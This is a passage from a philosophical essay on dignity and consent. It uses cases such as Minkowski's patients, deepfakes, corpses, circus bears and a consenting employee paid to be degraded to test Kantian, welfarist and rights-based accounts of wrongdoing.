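The theory also must not rule out too much. We may show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph or paint a celebrity's portrait without asking, and Kirkpatrick accepts that someone may fantasise over a yearbook picture. He explains that a painter interprets the subject through his own skill, whereas deepfake software simulates her using her biometric data as raw material. But a gifted painter might secretly make a lifelike pornographic picture of his neighbour by hand. Anyone who objects to the deepfake would probably object to the painting nearly as much, although no software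 has processed the neighbour's face. They may be objecting to the sexual disrespect, which is closer to what defenders of dignity have in mind than to forgery.

### What welfarists can say

Hedonists have to accept that a victim who never finds out is no worse off, but they can still say that we need rules against such acts. *Censorship, Environmentalism and Steubenville* (2013), a post on the blog The Big Questions, gives a simple version of this reply by arguing that legalising the rape of unconscious people would create an incentive to make people unconscious. We might add that people would be afraid to have operations. Welfarists of every kind can give this reply, because frightened patients are worse off on any theory of welfare.

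The post's next question is whether its readers would allow such rapes if the rapist took precautions so that the victim never learned of them. A hedonist can say no, since men who wanted to use this exception would be bad judges of their own precautions. Dan-Cohen agrees that it is easy to condemn Minkowski on grounds like these, but he thinks we condemn what the doctor did out of concern for those particular women, whatever would happen if other doctors copied him. Dan-Cohen is surely right about why most people condemn it, though a hedonist may be content to reach the same verdict for a different reason.

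Desire theorists can explain these supposedly harmless wrongs as harms to the women themselves, because they hold that frustrating a person's desires harms her. Minkowski's patients wanted their doctor not to have sex with them, and he frustrated that desire whether or not they knew it. Anyone who makes pornographic videos of a woman who doesn't want them made also frustrates her desire, even if she never finds out.

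But an act often wrongs someone without frustrating their desires, or the reverse. Healey points out that a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the patient wanted exactly that operation. In another of his examples, Bert asks whether he can come to Alison's party, and she says yes because she feels awkward, though she hopes he will stay away. If Bert comes, he frustrates her desire but does not wrong her. A desire theorist could say that the patient also wanted the surgeon to ask first, which is probably true of most patients. But a woman may equally want nobody to fantasise about her, and few people think that a man who silently does so violates her rights.

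Objective list theorists can say that control over one's own body, or respect from other people, is good for a person whether or not she knows that she has it. Gardner and Shute anticipate this reply and object that saying the violation itself harms the victim amounts to calling her defiled, which reminds them of old talk about fallen women. This objection seems unfair, because we can say that a man may be worse off if his wife secretly despises him without implying that he is defiled.

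Their better objection is that calling the pure case harmful may not explain why it is wrong. If we put freedom from violation on the list only because violating people is wrong, we can't then use the harm to explain the wrong. An objective list theorist needs an independent reason to think the rape was bad for the woman.

A wrong may harm someone even if she never discovers it. Suppose two lives feel exactly the same from the inside, but in one of them a doctor rapes the woman without her ever knowing. If you had to choose one of these lives for your daughter, you would choose the one without the rape, and you would do so for her sake, which suggests that the other life is worse for her. But if the only difference were that a stranger had once slept in her spare room while she was away, you might hardly care. The objective list reply, that some things are bad for us even if they never affect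 our experience, therefore works well for rape but badly for trespass. The appeal to useful rules is most convincing for trespass, so a welfarist may need both replies.

Kirkpatrick's theory doesn't show that the man who naps in your bed makes you worse off. Kirkpatrick says that having authority over what others may do is good for us for its own sake, which sounds like an item on an objective list. The value of this authority may explain why you have a right to refuse the man, but you still have the authority when he violates that right.

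A welfarist can accept any of these replies without condemning Ruth's evening, because she knew what the man was going to do and gained on balance. The welfarist can consistently say that Minkowski harmed his patients without their knowing it and that the rich man did Ruth a favour.

### Respect for the dead

Rosen thinks our duties to corpses are a deeper puzzle than undiscovered wrongs, which at least have living victims. He uses these duties to ask whether an act must benefit somebody to be good. Most people would say yes, and utilitarians take it for granted, provided that we count animals as well as people. The philosopher Joseph Raz endorses, more or less without argument, the similar principle that whatever is good or bad is so, ultimately, because of what it contributes to human life. Rosen calls this view humanism and rejects it. People disagree about whether to bury corpses, burn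 them or leave them to the vultures, but nearly all think we must treat them with respect, even though the corpse doesn't benefit.

A utilitarian can answer that respect for the dead benefits the living. A reply on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer readers' questions, points out that if we expected no respect after death, we would, for instance, spend a lot of worry and effort making sure our property went to the right people. Funerals also comfort relatives. These benefits explain quite well why customs about the dead are so widespread and why they can differ so much, since almost any ritual will do if people are used to it.

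The appeal to a useful rule is a less satisfying explanation of what is wrong with a single act. Suppose a mortuary attendant uses the body of a man with no family as a coat stand. Nobody finds out, and the custom of respecting the dead survives. The utilitarian can say only that the attendant broke a useful rule, as the hedonist said about Minkowski. If the man wanted people to leave his body in peace, a desire theorist can add that the attendant acted against his wishes. The AskPhilosophers reply makes the related point that destroying a dead person's work can reduce the value of the life they led.

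Rosen gives an example meant to rule out such answers. According to Sherif Girgis's 2013 review of the book in Commonweal, Rosen thinks that we also owe respect to the corpses of fetuses, although he does not believe that fetuses are persons. A fetus never had any wishes about its burial, so the duty can't depend on the wishes of someone who used to exist. But the example will persuade only those who share both of Rosen's judgments, and even they may find it hard to ignore the parents' feelings.

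Rosen's own explanation is thin. He does not want to say that corpses have a value of their own, so he says that we simply have a duty to act in ways that express respect. Jewish Review of Books' *Two or Three Concepts of Dignity* takes him to mean that people who mistreat a corpse injure their own dignity. Girgis instead reads him as saying that the duty is not owed even to ourselves, and asks what we are supposed to be respecting. If the answer isn't humanity, it is a strange coincidence that human corpses are the only things on Rosen's list besides persons.

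Darwall suggests the easier answer that mistreating a corpse can disrespect the person whose body it was, even though that person can no longer be harmed. This also explains why permission matters so much. Medical students may dissect the body of a woman who left it to their university, but not one stolen from a grave, even though dissection is no worse for one dead person than for the other.

A post on the blog Practical Ethics claims that we must appeal to dignity, not just rights, to condemn the British broadcaster Jimmy Savile as he deserves for violating corpses. If Darwall is right, it is not obvious why rights wouldn't be enough. People can decide while they are alive what may be done to their bodies after death, and hardly anyone has ever agreed to have their corpse violated.

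### Bears in skirts

Coetser (2023) recalls in *No Monkeys in My Circus* that circuses have made elephants stand on balls and bears ride small bicycles. Much of what is wrong with this is cruelty, which a welfarist will condemn as firmly as anyone. But Suzanne Cataldi, reflecting on a performance by circus bears in *Animals and the Concept of Dignity* (2002), thinks we should also ask about the animals' dignity. We can separate the two issues by imagining a bear with a spacious enclosure and a kind trainer who teaches her only with treats. Twice a day she walks on her hind legs in a frilly skirt while the crowd laughs. She seems to enjoy it, and is as well off as she would be without the show. Anyone who is still uncomfortable with the show must be objecting to something other than suffering.

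Alice Crary and Lori Gruen hold that people can wrong animals by subjecting them to indignities that don't reduce their welfare. Gruen had already argued in *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), an essay for the National Humanities Center, that autonomy and dignity, central issues in debates about human prisons, also help us think about captive animals.

Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage (2023), in *Caring animals and the ways we wrong them*, reach a similar conclusion about animals that look after one another. They think caring relationships are valuable in themselves, not just because animals enjoy them. If a dairy farmer leaves calves with their mothers only because contented cows give more milk, a welfarist might welcome this. Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage worry that concern for welfare can lead people to endorse the exploitation of care.

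The farmer may fail to appreciate something valuable, but it doesn't follow that he wrongs the cow. Someone who burns a fine painting also fails to appreciate something valuable, but he doesn't wrong the painting. The cow is a better candidate for being wronged, since her life can go well or badly, but if it is going well, we still need an explanation of how the farmer wrongs her.

Critics of animal dignity say the idea projects human meanings onto animals. The bear doesn't know what a skirt is or why people are laughing. She also has no rank in human society, and treating her like an animal can hardly insult her.

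Zuolo (2016), in *Dignity and Animals*, proposes two tests for any conception of dignity: it must add something to our other moral ideas, and it must be definite enough to guide us. The second test is difficult to pass. Loder (2016), a legal scholar who defends animal dignity, finds dignity in animals that act out of character and exceed what we expect of their kind. A bear who taught herself to ride a bicycle, for example, might be magnificent. This complicates the view that an animal loses its dignity when people make it behave unnaturally.

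Defenders can reply that the circus did the projecting. The crowd laughs because the trainer has dressed the bear as a lady and she makes a ridiculous one. If someone pinned a rude notice to a baby, the baby wouldn't understand it either, and we would still call it disrespectful. This answers the charge of projection well, but it mainly shows something unattractive about the people laughing. To show that they degrade the bear, defenders have to say what standing she has and how the crowd treats her as having less. Most of us can do that for a baby, who has the standing of any other human being. It is much harder to explain why we owe it to a bear not to laugh at her. A welfarist can add that people who learn to find bears ridiculous may care less when bears suffer, which would be a reason to stop the show even if this bear has no complaint.

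### Nobody agreed to any of this

Minkowski's patients consented only to a medical examination, and the sleeping woman, the absent householder and the woman in the deepfake didn't consent to anything. In each case someone ignored a person's right to decide, so we can explain the wrong without mentioning dignity. Dan-Cohen says that Minkowski violated his patients' autonomy, and that people who add that he offended against their dignity do so "mostly for good rhetorical measure". To show that dignity matters apart from autonomy, he turns to examples in which the victim agrees or is content, such as the wife in *Brown* or a happy slave.

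Kirkpatrick's theory even implies that consent removes the wrong. He thinks you can permit a deepfake of yourself that will harm you, and that its maker then doesn't wrong you. The cases of the animals and the fetuses are different, because a right to decide can't explain our duties to them. But for the same reason, we can't learn from these cases what happens when someone does decide, as Ruth did.

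Gardner and Shute are more useful here because they think something can remain wrong after consent. A man who pays a prostitute for sex typically uses her as an object, they say, and this is dehumanising even if her consent is genuine. It would be too easy for him to reply that he respected her wishes and that any degradation was her own doing. But they also think her right to sexual autonomy allows her to license what he does. Letting people decide by consent what happens to their bodies is the best general protection against their being used, and treating a woman as unable to make that decision would dehumanise her further. People must have some room to go wrong and "to permit others to go wrong with them".

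Gardner and Shute conclude that the client acts wrongly but does not wrong the prostitute, or at least not in the way a rapist wrongs his victim. If the same reasoning applies outside sex, the rich man should be ashamed of how he treated Ruth, but she has no grounds for complaint against him.

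## Does consent stop a person from being used merely as a means?

Gardner and Shute's claim that a client can use a willing prostitute as an object belongs to a tradition that goes back to Kant, who held that we must never use people merely as means. If someone can use you merely as a means even when you consent, Kant's principle might explain what the rich man did wrong. But many of Kant's interpreters think that consent separates merely using people from using them acceptably.

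### Price and dignity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant looks for a command that binds everybody, whatever they want. Most of our aims can't support one. If you want to play the piano, you have a reason to practise, but the reason disappears when you lose interest. Kant concludes that such a command would need something of absolute worth, an end in itself, and says that every rational being is such an end.

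Kant thinks everything has either this dignity or a price. In a passage that Capener quotes, he says that what has a price "can be replaced by something else", as a broken chair can, but that a person has no equivalent. People may still work for money. Fahmy notes that Kant gave skill and diligence in work a price, so Ruth does not sell her dignity when she does someone's accounts. The rich man could say that he, too, bought only her time and effort. The contrast between price and dignity doesn't answer him, because it doesn't explain why paying someone to crawl is different from paying them to add up figures.

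Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that dignity is a status rather than an enormous value, and that having it means belonging to the group for whom our principles of action must be able to hold. This fits the earlier point that the man could violate Ruth's dignity without taking it away. Similarly, officials who turn a citizen away from the polls violate his status as a citizen but don't remove it.

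Kant's Formula of Humanity requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in others, always also as an end and "never merely as a means". According to Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, "humanity" here means the capacity to act on rational principles and to choose ends independently of inclination, not the human species. This capacity is inseparable from the rest of a person, so using someone's body counts as using their humanity, much as running one program counts as using the computer. The man therefore can't say that he hired only Ruth's hands and knees.

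The formula allows us to use people, but not merely as a means. In one of Kant's examples, you use a mason to build a house, and he uses you to earn money. The man certainly used Ruth, and she used him too, so whether he violated the formula depends on whether he used her merely as a means.

### Did Ruth consent in the right way?

Kant illustrates using someone merely as a means with a false promise. A man who needs money borrows some and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. Kant says the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment. Interpreters have drawn very different tests for mere use from that remark.

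The simplest test is that we use people merely as means when we use them without their actual consent. The borrower fails this test because the lender consented to a loan, not to the borrower keeping the money. Ruth knew what the man was going to do and consented to it, so he passes.

Kleingeld thinks that actual consent matters, but that whether someone is used merely as a means depends on the user's principles. The user must make the use conditional on the other person's consent, and must do so as a matter of moral principle. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who selects victims for agonising medical experiments. One victim, a radical utilitarian, happens to consent because he thinks the results will do enormous good. The dictator laughs at him and carries on. It would be odd if the dictator used all her victims merely as means except him. Even if she chose only willing victims because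 she found that funny, she would still fail Kleingeld's test, because her reason for requiring consent would not be a moral one.

On this account, whether the man used Ruth merely as a means depends on why he left her free to refuse. He did if he was only afraid of the police, but not if he thought he had no right to make her crawl against her will, although the evening would have gone the same way in both cases. He could think he had no such right and still believe she belongs on the floor, just as a snob can look down on his servants and think he has no right to beat them.

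Kleingeld would still object to what the man does. She says we must not ask others to consent to degrading uses, and that humiliation and contempt are wrong even though they are not cases of mere use. But these objections don't follow from her account of mere use, and she doesn't explain why they still apply when Ruth agrees.

Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill place more emphasis on the word "cannot". The lender can't consent to a false promise because he doesn't know it is false, and if he found out, he could only pretend to accept it. A mugger's victim can't consent either, because the mugger will take the money whatever she says. For O'Neill, consent is possible only if a person could stop or change what is happening by refusing. Ruth could have done so at any point in the evening.

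Critics complain that this test condemns too much. A jogger who has collapsed can't consent to resuscitation, and a suspect can't avoid arrest by objecting to it. Japa Pallikkathayil adds the case of someone who decides what to wear by looking out of the window to see whether passers-by are wearing coats. This person uses the passers-by without giving them a chance to refuse, but does nothing wrong. These examples show that we may sometimes use people who can't consent. To defend the man, we would need the different claim that we may always use people who can, which O'Neill doesn't make. As Fahmy points out, O'Neill offers only a sufficient condition for mere use, so the man may still be merely using someone even though her test doesn't condemn him.

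Kant also says that the lender cannot "contain the end" of the borrower's action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes a problem for one test of this kind. Two players who both want to win a championship can't share each other's end, but they don't wrong each other by playing fairly. Ruth is in a better position to share the man's end than the players are to share each other's, even though his end is to enjoy treating her as an inferior, which sounds like something she couldn't share. She wants him to have his evening so that she can have her leave.

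### Did she have good enough reasons?

Derek Parfit proposed asking what people could rationally consent to. On his view, you can rationally consent to something if you have sufficient reasons to, and reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting. Your own well-being and the good of strangers both give you such reasons. Ruth's six months of leave seem an excellent reason to put up with a dull evening. To use Parfit's test against the man, someone would first have to show that his contempt gave her a decisive reason to refuse.

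Suppose a surgeon could save five people by taking a healthy patient's organs. The patient has strong reasons to refuse, but the good of the five might also give him sufficient reason to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, under this test, the surgeon might then not be using him merely as a means, even if the patient is begging for his life. This is a serious objection to letting good reasons replace consent, but it doesn't support criticism of Ruth's evening, because she had good reasons and also agreed.

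Parfit also roughly defined mere use in terms of attitudes. We use people merely as means if we regard them as tools, ignore their well-being and moral claims, and would treat them in whatever way suited us. The rich man may regard Ruth this way even though she consented. But Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a barista the same way and pays for his coffee like everyone else. The gangster's attitude is appalling, but he does nothing wrong by buying coffee. If the rich man behaved worse than the gangster, it must be because he acted on his attitude and told Ruth about it. We still need to know why that was wrong when she had accepted it.

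One case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is a harder challenge to the idea that consent is enough. A mother can't afford to give her children a good education, and a rich person offers to pay their fees if she becomes his personal slave. He doesn't threaten her, and she knows what she is agreeing to. Many people think he would still be using her merely as a means. Besides lasting longer, this bargain differs from Ruth's evening in two ways that could explain that reaction. Unlike Ruth, the mother is under pressure because she has no other way to get her children a good education, and she couldn't change her mind once she became a slave.

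### Duties that consent can't lift

Fahmy thinks interpreters have read too much into the example of the false promise. Consent seems decisive there because people can lift our duty not to take their money by agreeing to a gift or a loan. On her view, I use you merely as a means if I violate a duty to you by using you, whether or not your consent could lift that duty.

This deals with the earlier counterexamples. The passer-by who resuscitates the jogger violates no duty to him, and neither does a police officer who makes a lawful arrest. But we need to know which duties consent can't lift. Fahmy adapts a suggestion by the legal theorist Victor Tadros that if it would be wrong for you to do something to yourself for some end, it is wrong for me to do it to you for that end, even with your consent. She thinks that we must not kill ourselves for merely optional ends, because we would destroy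 the capacity for morality that gives us dignity. So I may not kill you for such an end either, even if you agree. She argues similarly that we must not disown our equal standing with others, and that nobody else may deny it, even with our permission.

If Fahmy is right, the rich man used Ruth merely as a means. But Fahmy's argument about killing is much easier to accept than her argument about disrespect. Death deprives a person of everything, so even someone who cares only about welfare could be wary of consensual killing. That reason doesn't apply to Ruth's case, since she kept all her capacities and gained half a year of freedom.

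Tadros's suggestion also has strange results when we combine it with Kant's duties to ourselves, which include a duty to avoid gluttony. Suppose a host finds it funny to watch a greedy guest eat, and keeps refilling his plate. If the guest wrongs himself by eating so much, the suggestion implies that the host wrongs him too. The host is unkind, but a guest who asked for third helpings has little to complain about. Even if Ruth owed it to herself to refuse the man's offer, it may not follow that he wronged her when she accepted.

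Fahmy also appeals to Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he calls it contrary to duty "in every case" to deny people the respect that we owe to human beings in general. Because Kant never makes an exception for people who agree, Fahmy infers that consent can't lift this duty. But Kant was discussing arrogance, defamation and ridicule, whose victims have hardly ever agreed to them, so he may not have had cases like Ruth's in mind. Kant's remark that people must not forfeit the respect they can demand from others is better evidence for her view, though he may have been wrong about that.

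Fahmy admits that her account can't tell us what our duties are, because we have to know some of them before we can identify mere use. She compares mere use to wrongful coercion, which we also can't recognise without knowing people's rights. The comparison seems fair, but on her account we can't prove that the man acted wrongly by pointing out that he used Ruth merely as a means. We would first have to show that he violated a duty to her.

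### Was Kant talking about consent at all?

Kahn (2022), in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, goes further and argues that Kant had no consent test in mind. The German verb in the passage about the lender is *einstimmen*, which translators usually render as "agree". Kahn thinks "align" or "attune" would be closer. He examines twenty passages where Kant uses the verb or a related word, and finds that "consent" would be strained or nonsensical in sixteen of them. For example, "consent" doesn't fit a passage about the imagination's *Einstimmung* with the lawfulness of the understanding, because the imagination can't consent.

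Kant also held that unmarried people who have sex use each other merely as means, even if both are willing. Kahn infers that Kant can't have thought consent was enough to prevent mere use.

Kleingeld has good evidence for the opposing view. Kant's students recorded him saying that a servant under contract "must also will it", and Kant often says that we need the agreement of people whose work or property we use. But this evidence shows only that consent is often necessary. Ruth's case depends on whether consent is sufficient, and Kahn's example is hard to answer on that point.

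Kant's view of unmarried lovers doesn't much help critics of the rich man, though. Kant was confident that such lovers merely use each other even when both want the relationship, but hardly anyone now believes that they wrong each other just by sleeping together. His example should make us wary when we think we see mere use in Ruth's evening. Kahn thinks we have to judge what an action means, given the agent's intentions and culture, and that consent is one consideration. He would not replace the consent test with another. People who already disagree about what the man did to Ruth will probably also disagree about what his action meant.

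### What the person has reason to accept

Schaber (2022), in *Das Instrumentalisierungsverbot*, also rejects actual consent as the test, because that test would allow people to enslave anyone who volunteered. He proposes that I use you merely as a means if I use you for my purposes and you have no reason to consent to the way I treat you. Whether you have such a reason doesn't depend on what you believe. A taxi driver has a reason to drive people around for money, but nobody has a reason to let a robber take their wallet.

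Suppose that I get money from you by a false promise and give it to famine relief. Schaber argues that I used you merely as a means even though you had a reason to donate, because you had no reason to let me deceive you when I could have asked openly. Ruth, however, had a reason to put up with the rich man's contempt, since she could get his £20,000 only by doing so. A critic of the man therefore can't use the same argument to say that she had a reason to want the money but none to accept his contempt.

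A robber's victim also has a reason to hand over her wallet, since he may shoot her if she refuses. But the rich man, unlike the robber, did not coerce Ruth.

Taken literally, Schaber's condition is also very hard to meet, because almost any payment gives a person some reason to agree. He says that a surrogate mother would have no reason to consent if the pregnancy ruined her health, yet her fee would surely be a reason. He presumably means that she must have good enough reasons overall. We then have to weigh Ruth's leave against the man's contempt, and the leave seems to matter more unless contempt has some special weight that Schaber hasn't explained. According to Fahmy, Schaber says elsewhere that consent can't lift the duty not to degrade people, so he would probably condemn the man, but he couldn't base that judgment on this account of mere use.

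### Rights as assets

*Is Human Dignity the Ground of Human Rights?* describes rights as "assets" that you can normally waive if having them makes you worse off. People who defend the man can start from this ordinary idea, since a right against degradation that Ruth couldn't waive would have cost her £20,000. The essay allows that voluntary slavery may be an exception, because being a slave is incompatible with the respect people deserve.

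Kershnar and Kelly (2019), in *Rights and consent in mixed martial arts*, turn this idea into a general argument. They are replying to the philosopher Nicholas Dixon, who thinks that cage fighters treat each other as objects to be hurt, and that consent doesn't excuse them any more than it excuses dwarf-tossing. Their reply runs roughly as follows:

1. To wrong someone is to violate a duty that you owe them.
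2. If you owe someone a duty, they have a right that you fulfil it, so you can't wrong them without infringing a right.
3. Valid consent waives the right.
4. Nobody, therefore, wrongs a person who has validly consented.

Ruth's consent was valid, so the argument implies that the man didn't wrong her. It leaves open whether he acted wrongly without wronging anyone. Kershnar and Kelly set such wrongs aside, but Gardner and Shute's client may have committed one, and so may the rich man.

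Fahmy would reject premise 3, since she thinks there are duties we can't release each other from. Kershnar and Kelly defend it by appealing to autonomy. They argue that if people have rights so that they can shape their own lives, they should also be able to give those rights up. They compare this to a novelist's control over her characters. Forbidding her to kill one off would reduce her control over the novel, even if the rule made her richer.

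This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that rights exist to protect our control over our own lives. Kant used "autonomy" more narrowly, to mean the capacity to give oneself the moral law. A person with that capacity is bound by the laws she makes, as a legislator is. Kantians can therefore value autonomy and deny that we may waive every right, but they still have to show that we can't waive the right against degradation.

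Kershnar and Kelly also offer a dilemma for anyone who thinks degradation is wrong because of what it expresses. If it wrongs the victim only when she understands the message and suffers from it, the wrong seems to lie in the suffering. If she needn't do either, it is mysterious how a message that has no effect on her could wrong her, let alone seriously.

The first half of the dilemma is weak, because Gardner and Shute's point that a victim's distress is a response to the wrong also applies to insults. The second half is more troubling, because Ruth understood the man perfectly and hardly cared. If we say he seriously wronged her anyway, we should be able to explain how.

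A last defence of the fighters is that they often respect each other. The heavyweight Mark Hunt, for example, stops hitting opponents once he has knocked them out, without waiting for the referee to step in. The rich man can't use this defence, because he despised Ruth and told her so. Kershnar and Kelly would answer that his attitude is irrelevant as long as he kept to the terms she accepted. If Jones gives a book to Smith, who takes the gift as a sign that Jones is his inferior, the book is still Smith's. That is true, but it shows only that Smith hasn't stolen the book. If Smith then told Jones that he considered him inferior, we could still ask whether Smith had wronged him in some other way.

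### Is the formula enough?

So far the ban on mere use has not given us an independent argument against the man. His conduct tends to pass the tests based on consent, and we can use Fahmy's account to condemn him only if we already accept that Ruth couldn't release him from his duty to respect her. But the formula also requires us always to treat humanity as an end. Fahmy follows Thomas Hill in thinking that the ban on mere use depends on this positive command, so perhaps we should have started with it.

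Sincerely telling a woman that she belongs on the floor is hard to reconcile with treating her as an end. The man can't excuse himself by answering that humanity includes the capacity to choose ends, and that he helped Ruth achieve one she had chosen. He could have respected her choices equally well by never making the offer, or by giving her the money and keeping his opinion to himself, since her wish for six months off didn't require anyone to despise her.

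The formula therefore gives us a plausible reason to think badly of what the man did, but it shows that he wronged Ruth only if she could not waive the respect he owed her. Kant thought that no one can waive this respect, because we also owe it to ourselves and can't release ourselves from that duty. Dan-Cohen finds another argument for this view in Kant's work. Without such a premise, Ruth can say that the man owed the respect to her and that she waived it.

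## Is dignity anything more than welfare and autonomy?

If respecting a person means no more than respecting her choices, the rich man has an easy defence, because Ruth chose everything he did to her. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin took roughly this view of dignity in a 2003 article in the *British Medical Journal*. According to a chapter of the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, she argued that people who demand a dignified death really want patients to decide about their own life-sustaining treatment. In other debates, she thought, people say "dignity" when they mean something more definite, such as confidentiality, or use the word as a slogan in place of an argument. Macklin concluded that medical ethics could drop the concept "without any loss of content".

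In *The Stupidity of Dignity*, the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the council's volume when it came out in 2008. He called dignity relative, because Leon Kass, the council's first chairman, thought it shameful to lick an ice cream in the street and Pinker saw nothing wrong with it. He also called it fungible, because people readily trade it for other goods, as when they have a colonoscopy. And he thought it could do harm, because despots demand displays of it. Pinker accepted that people have an interest in not being humiliated, but he thought protecting this interest just means treating people as they wish to be treated, which is respect for autonomy. On this view, Ruth traded some dignity for six months' leave, much as a patient trades some for a diagnosis.

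Pinker's comparison isn't a good one. Dan-Cohen (2009), in *A Concept of Dignity*, doubts that there is a single concept of dignity and uses Pinker's article to illustrate the problem. Eating an ice cream or having a colonoscopy threatens a person's dignified bearing, but the doctor doesn't think the patient is a lower sort of human being. A better comparison would be with people who stay in well-paid jobs under contemptuous bosses. They may be sensible to stay, and Ruth may have been sensible to accept the man's offer, but that doesn't mean the boss or the man behaved well.

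Pinker also accused dignity's defenders of contradicting themselves, because they say both that slavery takes away a person's dignity and that nothing can. Waldron (2009) answers this sort of charge by comparing dignity with freedom. Jeremy Bentham mocked people who said that men are born free and then complained that so many were born slaves. But in a slave society a man can be free in law while somebody in fact holds him as a slave, and likewise a master can violate a slave's dignity without removing it.

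### Is autonomy enough?

Macklin's complaint that dignity is vague applies to autonomy too, as *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) points out. According to Commonweal, Paul Griffiths made the same reply to Pinker. Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings of "autonomy", listed in *Autonomy and Dignity*: a capacity, a condition, a right and an ideal. Autonomy's vagueness does little to defend dignity, since it doesn't excuse dignity's own vagueness, but which kind of autonomy a slave lacks will matter later.

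Schaber (2012), in *Menschenwürde*, argues more directly that respect for dignity and respect for autonomy are different things. If someone stops me from buying a piece of cake, he interferes with my autonomy, and he probably shouldn't. But nobody would say that he had violated my dignity, since violating someone's dignity is supposed to be among the gravest wrongs. Macklin could reply that dignity is the serious part of autonomy, so that every violation of dignity violates autonomy but not the other way round. Schaber thinks this leaves something out, because people who humiliate someone interfere with her choices but also deny that she is an equal with the right to decide what happens to her. He calls this right her normative authority over herself and identifies it with her dignity.

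Schaber's distinction is persuasive, but it doesn't clearly count against the rich man. On Schaber's account, someone who humiliates you conveys that he may do as he pleases with you. The rich man denied that Ruth was his equal, but he accepted that she had authority over herself by leaving the decision to her. Schaber adds that people have this authority even if they don't believe they do, as a slave might not, and that they can't give it up. But Ruth was using her authority when she accepted the offer, not giving it up, and she would have used it again if she had walked out.

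Other definitions of dignity are no more useful against him. *Dignity as recognition respect* reports Suzy Killmister's view that dignity is the capacity to uphold one's own principles, but Ruth had no principle against crawling. The same article objects that this definition leaves out infants, who have no principles to uphold. Macklin's view has a similar difficulty with patients who can't make choices, though she could say that we should respect them as persons. These cases are a good reason to want a broader idea than autonomy, but they involve people who can't consent, and Ruth could.

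Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, try to refute the sceptic with a single argument. They ask whether you could rationally consent to being beheaded merely because of your skin colour or religion. You would say no, and they claim that any sufficient reason you gave would appeal to your own dignity. But "I want to go on living" seems a sufficient reason, and a welfarist can give it.

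Dan-Cohen has a better reply to Macklin. Kant thought that people have dignity because they are autonomous, but it doesn't follow that respecting them means only respecting their autonomy. One can admire a violinist because of how she plays without admiring only her playing. Similarly, we might owe people respect because they can choose, and owe them more than deference to their choices. So we don't have to accept Macklin's reduction. To show that it is wrong, we need a case in which someone keeps their autonomy but is denied respect, and Baertschi suggests looking at voluntary slavery. If dignity were only autonomy, he says, voluntary slavery would not in itself violate it, and he thinks that only some libertarians would accept that.

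### The happy slave and the autonomous slave

Macklin could answer that slavery destroys autonomy even if the slave volunteers for it. Dan-Cohen tries to block this answer by describing a slave who has lost neither welfare nor freedom of choice. The argument goes in stages:

1. Imagine a slave who is quite happy with his lot. If slavery still wrongs him, the wrong can't be that it makes him miserable.
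2. The usual explanation is that he lacks freedom. But some free people have very few options, perhaps because of a severe disability, and a kind master may leave a slave with many more. If we measure autonomy by the options people actually have, this slave is the more autonomous of the two.
3. Since he is no worse off than the free person in either respect, and slavery still wrongs him, the wrong must be something else. Dan-Cohen thinks it is that slavery denies his equal moral worth.

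The obvious objection to the second stage is that a master can withdraw a slave's options whenever she likes. Dan-Cohen replies that we can allow for this by giving the slave more options. If he has ten good options, each with a 90 per cent chance of lasting, he can expect to keep nine, while the disabled man may have only five that are certain. We can also suppose that the slave's options are more secure than the free man's, because the master is too obsessive ever to change her policy and the free man has a disease that will soon leave him with no options.

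Some utilitarians would reject even the first step. R. M. Hare imagined an island called Juba where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for everyone's good, without cruel punishments. Free but poor people from the neighbouring island of Camaica regularly apply to become slaves there. *Slaves and Citizens* (2009) recounts that Hare thought it could be right not to abolish slavery in such a place. He also thought such a place very unlikely, since real masters probably wouldn't stay humane, and he condemned actual slavery because it increases misery. His position is consistent, but many people will find it hard to believe that slavery is wrong only because it usually has bad consequences.

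### Has the slave really kept his freedom?

Dan-Cohen treats the master's power as a risk to the slave's options, comparable to a natural hazard. Republican political philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, think this misses what is wrong with having a master. On their view, you are dominated, and therefore unfree, if someone else has the power to interfere in your life at will, even if she never uses it. A disease can take away a man's options without subjecting him to anyone's will, so the disabled man is free in this sense and the slave isn't. Even if the obsessive master never changes her policy, she still has the power to sell the slave or leave him to her nephew.

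Dan-Cohen partly anticipates this. He grants that the slave may lack autonomy in law, and asks why that should matter if it makes no difference to anyone's life. Republicans often answer that a slave has to flatter his master and watch her moods, but we can suppose that this slave does neither. They may then have to say simply that no adult is entitled to be another's master, which is close to saying that people have equal worth. So domination may be a more precise version of Dan-Cohen's explanation rather than a rival to it.

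Macklin could still accept this version. One of Feinberg's four meanings of autonomy is the right to govern oneself. She could say that the slave has the capacity to govern himself, and even does so most of the time, but lacks the right. Dan-Cohen has shown that slavery can be wrong even when it doesn't reduce a person's options, but not that it can be wrong without infringing autonomy in any sense.

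The rich man had no such power over Ruth, since she could leave at any moment. We can make the slave's position more like hers by giving him a legal right to leave and take another job. He then seems more like a servant with an insulting title than a slave. People would probably object to this arrangement much less than to slavery. If so, most of what they objected to in slavery was the master's power. The insult remains and may still be wrong, but the example of slavery now does little to show how wrong it is.

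### Mill on selling yourself

The autonomous slave might have agreed to be enslaved. Despite his harm principle, Mill denied that the state should enforce a contract of slavery. Sneddon quotes the passage, in which Mill gives two reasons. The first is that we let people make their own choices out of regard for their liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act. The principle of freedom, Mill says, cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". The second is that when someone chooses a way of life and stays in it, we can presume that it suits him, but a slave's staying is no evidence of this, because he isn't allowed to leave.

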